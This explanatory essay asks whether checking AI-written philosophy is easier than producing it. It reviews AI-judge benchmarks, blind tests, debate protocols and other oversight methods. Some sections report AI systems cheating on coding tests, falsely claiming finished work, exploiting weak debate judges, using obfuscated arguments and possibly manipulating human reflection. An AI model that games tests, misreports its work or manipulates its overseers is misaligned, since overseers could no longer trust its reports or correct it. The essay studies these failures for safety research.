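Careful rereading clearly helped, even without discussion. Cooper's first ratings in this test were 0.123 away from the final average, and her ratings after a second look were 0.077 away. She could consult the best AI judges' verdicts while rechecking, but this seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself.

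### How the models scored

To score the models, Cooper and colleagues mainly compared how a model and Cooper ordered two objections to the same text. If Cooper gave one objection 0.9 and another 0.2, a model that preferred the second lost 0.7. If her scores were 0.45 and 0.43, the same mistake cost only 0.02. The average losses over 856 pairs include:

| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
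| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random order | 0.173 |

Random guessing gets half the pairs wrong, so GPT-5's loss is equivalent to getting about 23 per cent of them wrong, with large differences counting for more than small ones. The differences between the top three models are within the margin of error. Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better. Cooper and colleagues had not assumed this, because training a model to please its users might make its judgement worse.

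People still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. On the 209 objections that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by a weighted average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. (Because of the weighting, these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

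Models were worse at scoring an objection than at picking the better of two. By one common measure of error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, only a few of the best models did better than a judge that gave every objection the average score of about 0.3. A model that can only rank objections might pick the best of ten but be unable to determine whether any of them succeeds.

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of similar models with and without "thinking", a feature that makes a model reason at length before it answers. Thinking slightly reduced the loss in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. For example, it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train thinking mostly on mathematics and code, where programs can verify the answers, and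 that the resulting skill doesn't transfer to philosophy.

However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the versions without the feature also wrote out some reasoning. The comparison shows that special training in reasoning added little beyond that, not that reasoning doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues also found that putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes.

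### What a score against human ratings means

A low loss means that a model agrees with Cooper, who may be wrong. Suppose a rater puts 80 per cent of pairs in the right order. A model that gets 90 per cent right, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, will agree with her on only 74 per cent. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes as she does will agree with her on every pair, though it gets only 80 per cent right. The dataset therefore can't show that a model judges philosophy better than the people who rated it.

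The argument about Aunt Dahlia shows that the raters' verdicts are open to dispute. The philosopher Mark Nelson published it in 1995 as a genuine counterexample to the view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Three raters thought the objection to premise 2 refuted it almost completely, so a model that sided with Nelson would lose marks. The raters may well be right, but philosophers disagree about how to tell a moral premise from a factual one.

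Models could also do well for the wrong reasons. Long objections written by Cooper and colleagues were almost always strong, while long ones written by models were disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore score well just by recognising the style. The raters did not see who had written an objection but could often tell. If they were too hard on AI prose, a model with the same bias would score better. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges, which helps correct her mistakes but not the ones she shares with the models.

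The dataset is still good evidence that the best models of 2025 judged objections much better than chance, but agreed with careful human raters less than those raters agreed with one another. Cooper and colleagues thought the top models were already approaching expert performance. The newest models they compared date from August 2025, so current ones may have closed the gap. But every judge in the dataset assesses objections that someone else found, so the scores don't show how well models find objections themselves.

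### Philosophers judging anonymous answers

People have also judged philosophy written by AI systems. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported a test of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that they had trained further on Daniel Dennett's work. They showed experts on Dennett his answer to a question and four answers from the model. The experts picked Dennett's answer about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random guessing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, says the experts told the answers apart less reliably than anticipated. Identifying an author is different from judging an argument, but many of the experts evidently found the imitations plausible.

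Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students each year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions, some by people and some by an AI system. In the interviews, participants were at first unfamiliar with AI and resistant to it, but came to accept it as a tool. By the end, they doubted on principle that it could do philosophy, because they thought it lacked understanding, a body and responsibility for what it said. But they had not become more pessimistic about its performance, and they increasingly recognised its competence in formal tasks.

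Justin Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) quotes the 2026 version of the study, which reports that participants credited the AI system with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. But the summary of the 2025 version lists originality among the system's significant shortcomings. The two reports could be consistent if participants criticised the system's originality in interviews and rewarded it in the blind ratings. Until that is clear, the study is weak evidence that philosophers find AI work original.

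Weinberg suggests that the participants may have changed their criteria after the answers met them. Meng and colleagues offer a kinder explanation, that the study led participants to think harder about what philosophy is. The participants' judgments need not be inconsistent, since someone can find an answer original and still deny that it is philosophy if nobody is committed to what it says.

The ratings matter more than the interviews for the question of checking, because they concern the text. Schwitzgebel thinks that readers should also consider authorship, and Daily Nous quotes him as saying that a growing part of a journal's function is to provide "evidence about evidence". Authorship doesn't help an overseer choose between two AI-written arguments, because she already knows that an AI system wrote both.

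With only 16 participants, a few unusual people could have skewed the results. Participants' attitudes may have changed because AI systems improved, because participants used them more, or because researchers kept asking about the subject.

### Ideas from an encyclopedia

Jacob Pfau, an AI researcher, designed a blind test to settle the question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. Three judges who had philosophy degrees or were studying for one would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI system. Each judge would rank the ideas by how impressed she would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI system would pass if at least two judges ranked its idea third or higher.

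The summaries would also describe earlier views, so that the judges could assess originality. One trader pointed out that Pfau could favour the AI system by choosing dull encyclopedia entries, so Pfau changed the rules to have each judge choose the entries for the next judge. He would still choose the AI ideas, in consultation with the previous judge, to give them the best chance. Another trader thought that an undergraduate degree wasn't enough for a judge, because people's standards rise as they learn more philosophy.

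More seriously, unreliable judges make the test easier to pass. If all three ranked the four ideas at random, each judge would avoid ranking the AI idea last three times in four, and the AI system would pass 84 per cent of the time. The judges also had to be unfamiliar with the encyclopedia ideas, which excludes many of the most famous ones. Failing would therefore have been more informative than passing. In mid-December 2025, when Pfau was drafting the judges' instructions, traders put the chance of a pass at 16 per cent.

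### The AI Philosophy Competition

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, says there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he writes that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to focus on minor technical points. He is still optimistic, because AI systems can formalise many theories and search for counterexamples on a scale people can't match. He expects this to work best in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where there is more to verify.

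The first AI Philosophy Competition may provide better evidence. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invite up to three original essays per entrant on any philosophical topic. An AI system must have produced most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants must explain how they made it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Kenny Easwaran. The best essays will win prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

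An excellent winning essay would show that an AI system can produce excellent philosophy with some human help, but not how often, because an entrant can generate a hundred essays and submit the best one. In that case the entrant has done much of the checking, so the essay is partly evidence of her judgement. Entrants' explanations of how they made their essays should help the judges notice this. Poor essays would be weaker evidence that AI systems can't do philosophy, since the prizes are small and the entrants may not have found the best methods.

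The competition also has no human essays for comparison, and the judges know that AI systems wrote most of what they read. They may be harsher than they would be with a colleague's paper, or more generous because they expected less. If the organisers published each judge's scores separately, other researchers could measure how much leading philosophers agree about the same essays.

Every entry needs a human "custodian" who gives a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email about this rule from a correspondent that called itself Clips and claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. Clips had written an essay but could not find a custodian. It argued that the results would show only "what an AI does when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the email was a joke. The objection is not very strong, because a custodian can submit the essay without changing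 it. Guidance and selection by human entrants probably affect the results much more.

### Comparing producing and checking directly

None of these studies was designed to compare producing with checking by giving the same people or models both tasks on the same material. The dataset of rated objections comes closest, because language models wrote half of the objections and also judged them. The models' objections were disproportionately weak, while the best models ranked objections in roughly the same order as Cooper did. One would expect this if models recognise good objections more easily than they write them. But the models that wrote the weak objections may not be the ones that judged best, and Cooper and colleagues chose which objections to include. There is also no common scale for comparing an objection's quality with a judge's loss.

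A better test would have a model write ten objections to a text and choose the best. Human raters who did not know its choice would then score all ten. If the chosen objections regularly scored higher than the average of the ten, the model could recognise better work than it typically produces. Philosophers could take the same test, with other philosophers as raters.

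## What can overseers do if checking philosophy is no easier than producing it?

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 philosophical arguments, of which 100 are sound. An overseer accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. She judges 81 per cent of the arguments correctly, but only 90 of the 270 she accepts, or a third, are sound.

Developers could make this worse by training the system to write arguments that she approves of. If 40 per cent of the unsound arguments now get past her, she accepts 360 of them, and the sound share falls to a fifth. Adding a second overseer with the same error rates helps only if the two make different mistakes:

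| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| One overseer, unsound arguments tuned to please her | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Two overseers with independent mistakes | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Two overseers with identical mistakes | 90 | 180 | 33% |

For 90 per cent of the accepted arguments to be sound, a single overseer would have to reject all but ten of the 900 unsound ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates for philosophy.

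### Why errors may go unnoticed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much more capable one. Deciding whether a philosophical premise is true seems to be another such task.

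They expect people to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, a system might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model taking the test recognize it as a test. Some AI arguments may use concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers may have to rush because there is so much to read.

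There is some evidence that current systems produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished one in 29 per cent of samples. But they also say people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so their claim about undetected errors is mostly a prediction.

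Their last reason is that the errors in different pieces of AI research may be correlated. Suppose an overseer has accepted ten arguments for the same conclusion, and each has a one in three chance of being sound. The conclusion is true if at least one of them is sound. If the arguments were independent, the chance of that would be 98 per cent. But if all ten relied on the premise that nobody is responsible for an act she could not have avoided, they might be either all sound or all unsound, and the chance would still be only one in three. The system could probably also write ten equally plausible arguments for the opposite conclusion. Treating those as independent would make the opposite conclusion 98 per cent likely too, and the two conclusions can't both be that likely.

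Correlations can arise because AI systems share training data, reviewers share biases, or a whole field shares assumptions. An overseer could ask an AI system to pick out the few most important arguments, so that she has fewer connections to look for. Bowkis and colleagues point out that she would then have to trust its selection.

### Judging the work and judging its source

An overseer can also consider where an argument came from. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into the peer review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

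Most people combine the two. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because she doubts that the suspect could have made it up. If he could invent a perfect story about anything, the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a well-constructed argument is weak evidence if it comes from a system that can construct one for either side.

Schwitzgebel's case for considering authorship is an example of evaluating the process that produced an argument. For an AI system, the relevant evidence includes its record on other tasks and whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings. Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that similar evidence about AI may be harder to get. Good intentions are also weaker evidence of being right in philosophy than they are elsewhere. Kant and Constant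 disagreed about whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer, so at least one of them was mistaken, though both were presumably sincere.

Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest in what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods settle much and people have to rely on thinking and arguing. He defines it by how people check the work, not by what it takes to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates do count.

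Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because they disagree about it so widely and for so long. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right. An overseer who only wants work at the level of the best human philosophers needs to recognise good work, not true conclusions. Carlsmith still finds the amount of disagreement about quality discouraging. He leaves open whether conceptual research will be harder to automate than experimental science, since AI systems doing conceptual research don't have to wait for experiments to finish.

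### Debate

Debate between AI systems borrows an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a more capable prover whom she doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess. So if he is right 20 times in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference, because guessing would succeed that often only about one time in a million.

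In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question. Each system attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge decides only the point on which the exchange ends. They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, including finding the best move in many games. If judging an argument is like judging a move in chess, debate looks well suited to philosophy, because the judge has to follow only one line of objections and replies.

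The proof assumes that the judge gets the final point right. Anyone can recognise a win or a loss at the end of a game, but a debate about knowledge might end with the question of whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. A judge who answers that question wrongly will choose the wrong winner.

The assumption of perfect play causes another problem. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in a very long argument for it. The dishonest side can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain an error that neither side can locate. The judge can't accept every argument in which the opponent finds no mistake, but rejecting every argument too long to check would mean rejecting some correct ones. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this problem had arisen in experiments with human debaters.

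One famous philosophical argument has two premises. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. This is plainly false, but philosophers have never agreed on what is wrong with the argument. Timothy Williamson thinks that one particular step is false and that nobody can know which. Others doubt that every step is simply true or false. People can still reject the argument because they already know that one grain isn't a heap. An overseer would have more trouble with a long series of small steps towards a conclusion that she couldn't judge independently.

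*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

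Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the estimator suspects a mistake somewhere. It can give each step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

An honest prover can fail even when all 1,000 steps are true. Each estimate is then too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, which may be too little to demonstrate, but together these errors make the true conclusion look more likely false than true. The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability only to be useful, not to be safe. Without it, an honest prover may fail to establish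 a true conclusion, but an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument.

Philosophical arguments more often depend on one disputed premise than on 1,000 almost certain steps. One reader might think there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody is responsible for an act she could not have avoided, while another thinks the chance is 70 per cent, and no record of past results shows who is closer. The parts of an argument may also be correlated. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, co-written by Irving and Bowkis, says that existing methods, including debate, do not handle correlated parts satisfactorily.

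### Experiments with debate

The latest experiments give debate some support when people are the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

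Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements and answered questions about it, accuracy barely changed, going from about 51 to 49 per cent. Judges had to choose between the two statements, so even after reading a debate they did less than eight percentage points better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3 per cent.

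The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had learned anything general.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though chance could explain the fall. Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar judges, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. A panel of copies of one model may therefore be a poor substitute for several different judges.

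Human judges also respond to things irrelevant to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not that side was right.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work, debate did well in experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so they could quote the relevant evidence. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves, and one group found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling which answer was right. This is a further reason for caution about philosophy, because two systems arguing about free will have no hidden passage to quote, and nobody has shown that they are better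 than a philosopher at telling which side is right.

Using debate for training raises further problems. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one proposed argument for the safety of debate-trained systems depends on a trustworthy judge and on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, how training converges, and how widely the systems explore.

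### Splitting an argument into parts

An overseer who can't judge a whole argument may be able to judge it piece by piece. She could have one person check the logic, another look for ambiguous words and a third assess each premise, with AI systems helping at every stage. This works if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and if she knows how to combine the verdicts.

Carlsmith doubts that splitting a task always makes it easy enough. He thinks a large team of online gig workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the work into many small questions. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts will need judgement too. They think splitting can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

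Splitting a philosophical argument into parts can leave the hardest question unresolved. The free will argument divides easily into two premises and a conclusion that follows from them. But checking premise 1 means asking whether the man in Frankfurt's story, who could not have acted otherwise, is responsible. That question is shorter than the original, but philosophers still disagree about the answer.

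Splitting an argument among checkers can also hide equivocation. Suppose one person sees only the first premise of the argument for psychological egoism, and another sees only the second. Each may read "her own desires" in the sense that makes their premise plausible, without noticing that the argument is valid only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises. To prevent this, someone who has read the whole argument has to notice the ambiguity and fix the phrase's meaning before dividing up the work.

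### Showing the reader the hidden choices

Software can also show the choices behind an answer and what would follow from different ones. Pensatura does something similar when it records rival interpretations of a source. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a question such as "Should we fear death?" into a branching series of decisions. The reader first chooses how to approach the question, for example by analysing what "fear" and "death" mean or by starting from people's experience of facing death. Later she may have to decide whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. She can go back, choose differently and compare the answers.

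One language model generates the decisions, and a second checks them. For instance, the second model looks for options that contradict earlier choices. It also tries to think of plausible options that are missing, and a decision passes if the model can't think of any. The researchers adjusted the system with the help of a philosophy professor, an alignment researcher and a poet. Its checks then agreed with the experts' verdicts on 91 per cent of new test cases.

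Ye and colleagues tested the system on 15 students, five of whom used it for philosophy. These five discussed a question of their choice with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. They then explored the branching answers for up to 20 minutes and revised what they had written. All five essays changed:

| Question | What changed |
|---|---|
| Is being happy different from thinking you are happy? | The student added two open questions |
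| Are you still choosing if someone can predict your choices perfectly? | A genuine choice now also requires deliberation |
| Without struggle, what is left to admire in a person? | Struggle now affects admiration |
| Should we fear death? | The student separated different readings of the question and added a reason |
| Is being identical different from being indistinguishable? | The answer changed from yes to no |

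One student said the system had shown her where the answers differed. Another worried about "losing the plot, losing the original question", but found the system helpful in the end.

The study doesn't show that the essays got better. Nobody judged them against an independent standard, and every student used ChatGPT first, so extra time may explain some of the changes. The student who reversed her answer about identity concluded that a thing is nothing more than its observable properties. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black raised a well-known problem for views like this by imagining a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres, which seem to share all their properties but are two things. Her new answer may be right, but it isn't obviously an improvement.

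The search for missing options is limited too, because it finds only the options that the checking model can think of. A reader of Epicurus who is offered the experience premise but not the existence premise may refute the weaker version of his argument and believe she has considered every possibility.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers could train a system on questions that people can check and hope that it reasons equally well about ones they can't. They can partly test this. In Carlsmith's example, people can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level. Developers train a system on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. Good results are some evidence that it will also do well on the hardest problems, unless it is deliberately misleading its testers.

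Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version by Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI. Developers would build several extremely capable systems that form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The developers would find out which system did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust its answers to questions that nobody can check.

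Such a contest can't separate systems that do equally well on the checkable questions. For example, it couldn't choose between two systems that make the same predictions in physics, even if one counts the intuition that it is wrong to push someone in front of a trolley as strong evidence about morality and the other ignores it. The contest might even select the worse philosopher, since a preference for simple theories could help in physics but cause mistakes in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right answers in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but he still considers the contest arguably the most promising plan.

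Evidence that skill transfers to philosophy is limited. In the dataset of rated objections, the "thinking" feature, which developers probably train mostly on mathematics and code, made little difference to how well models judged. Bowkis and colleagues don't regard models' good writing as evidence of transfer, because people can judge writing directly and developers can train on their judgements. They also point out that measuring how well a skill transfers to a task requires being able to evaluate performance on that task.

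Carlsmith suggests a partial way round this. Researchers could deliberately write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice the mistakes, and test whether AI assistance helps them. The researchers would know where the mistakes were, so they could score the results. This could show whether a method helps people find a planted equivocation, but it would be weaker evidence about mistakes that philosophers haven't yet recognised. For example, a researcher planting errors in 1960 would probably not have chosen the claim that knowledge is justified true belief.

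Developers could also run a historical test by training a model only on texts from before 1963, showing it Gettier's paper among weaker ones, and seeing whether it recognised which was important. Carlsmith mentions this kind of training for forecasting, but warns that it would be much more expensive than using events that happened after a model's normal training ended. A result for one paper wouldn't prove much, so researchers would need many examples on which philosophers later agreed.

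### Reasoning that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will have to answer some philosophical questions without human help when they face situations to which people have never applied their concepts. They need to be both capable of human-like philosophy, which he defines as the kind people would endorse on reflection, and disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable by default, so he worries more about their disposition.

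He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people might extend their existing moral views to medical experiments on pigs in several consistent ways. They could still care which way an AI system chose, because they want it to continue their own way of thinking. Philosophers often describe such thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree.

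Under this proposal, the overseer no longer has to check whether a conclusion is true, but she still has to check whether people would accept it after enough reflection. She can't observe that reflection, and different people might reach different conclusions. Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy a system should follow as similar to the question of whose values it should serve, and takes no strong position on either.

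An AI system could also influence the reflection it was supposed to follow. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A very capable system might be able to predict that people's answer to a question will depend on how it presents the question. Asking people whether they are being manipulated then can't settle the matter, because the system has to choose how to ask. Trolley problem experiments suggest that this worry is realistic, since the order of the cases changed philosophers' verdicts even when the researchers told them to consider both sides. If people's considered views depend on the order of the arguments, there may be no single view that they would endorse on reflection.

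Carlsmith thinks AI systems don't have to copy human reasoning exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly in the situations that matter, and he thinks the same could be true of an AI system. He also thinks ordinary safety requires little sophisticated philosophy, because a system doesn't need a theory of ethics to know that people don't want it to kill them.

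### Limiting reliance

When an overseer can't make the check more reliable, she can still reduce the harm from mistakes. If a third of the arguments she accepts are sound, acting on them does more good than harm on average only if a sound argument does more than twice as much good as an unsound one does harm. If only a fifth are sound, it has to do more than four times as much good. This is a little too pessimistic, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Making decisions reversible reduces the harm. For example, a research funder who reads a convincing argument against experiments on pigs could suspend them for a year instead of banning them permanently.

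Carlsmith points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He thinks the greatest danger comes from permanent mistakes, and gives early decisions about space colonisation and global governance as possible examples. But people can't always tell in advance which decisions they will be able to reverse. Bowkis and colleagues describe how an error can spread when later work builds on it. If an AI system proposes a flawed measure of safety, every project that tries to improve a model's score on that measure will inherit the flaw.

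Delay gives other people time to find objections. More than 40 years passed between Gödel writing down his ontological argument and a computer finding the contradiction in it. Few decisions can wait that long, and competitors may not wait at all. Delay can also do moral harm. If the funder continues the experiments while philosophers argue, nobody can later undo what happens to the pigs, but pausing the experiments for a year may delay a treatment that would have saved lives. The overseer therefore still needs some view about which mistake would be worse.

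She can also ask AI systems for objections instead of verdicts. If a system reports that an argument changes the meaning of "desire" between its premises, she can compare the two sentences and decide for herself, whereas a report that the argument has no serious flaws gives her nothing specific to check. If the objections lead her to reject half of the 180 unsound arguments she would otherwise have accepted, along with nine of the 90 sound ones, the share of accepted arguments that are sound rises from 33 to 47 per cent. It doesn't rise if the systems miss the same flaws as she does.

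She also has to be able to judge the objections. In the argument about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4 endorsed an objection that three human raters considered almost worthless, and an overseer who trusted the model would have rejected the argument for a bad reason. AI systems can be more persuasive than expert human debaters, so they may also make a weak objection sound strong. A system could favour one side without saying anything false, by objecting only to conclusions it had learned to oppose. An overseer would notice this more easily if she asked for objections to both a conclusion and its denial, and used systems from different companies. These steps wouldn't help with a bias that all the systems had picked up from similar training data.

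### Progress without a perfect checker

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out, more hopefully, that human societies regularly discover new truths even though they have never had a perfect checker. He suggests that developers study how people manage this and train AI systems in similar ways.

He describes several ways people make progress. They run experiments and see which ideas solve practical problems. They review one another's work, although Hubinger is sceptical of peer review because it can reward papers that merely look impressive. Some people care about a problem, spend years on it and share what they find, even when they fail. In markets, investors can profit by backing good ideas before anyone knows the results. The corresponding training methods would reward AI systems for good results, for favourable reviews, for what they learn by thinking about a problem at length,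 or for accurate forecasts and ideas that change those forecasts.

A critic replies that experiments and markets don't seem to apply to philosophy, because nobody eventually finds out whether a theory of free will is true the way investors find out whether a product sells. Since Hubinger distrusts peer review, that leaves people who work on philosophical problems in good faith. An AI system could play this role only if it were already trustworthy and good at philosophy, and overseers don't know how to check that. Checking is even harder because, as Dai points out, philosophy has no agreed account of its own method.

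One researcher who works on markets for mathematical claims suggests mixing in some claims that people can test. Without them, the AI systems in such a market might profit by agreeing on a convenient story, whether or not it was true. A few experimental results might be enough to make that unprofitable. The researcher has not tested the idea, even on artificial data. It would help only with philosophical claims that are connected to testable ones, such as a theory of consciousness that predicts what people will report in an experiment.

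Philosophers sometimes abandon a theory without an experiment. Critics of logical positivism pointed out that its principle about meaning seems to be neither true by definition nor empirically testable, so by its own standard it would be meaningless. This objection was one of several that eventually persuaded most philosophers to give up the theory. But few theories fail by their own standards. Kantians and utilitarians can each state a consistent view about lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is, so an overseer can't choose between them by checking consistency alone.
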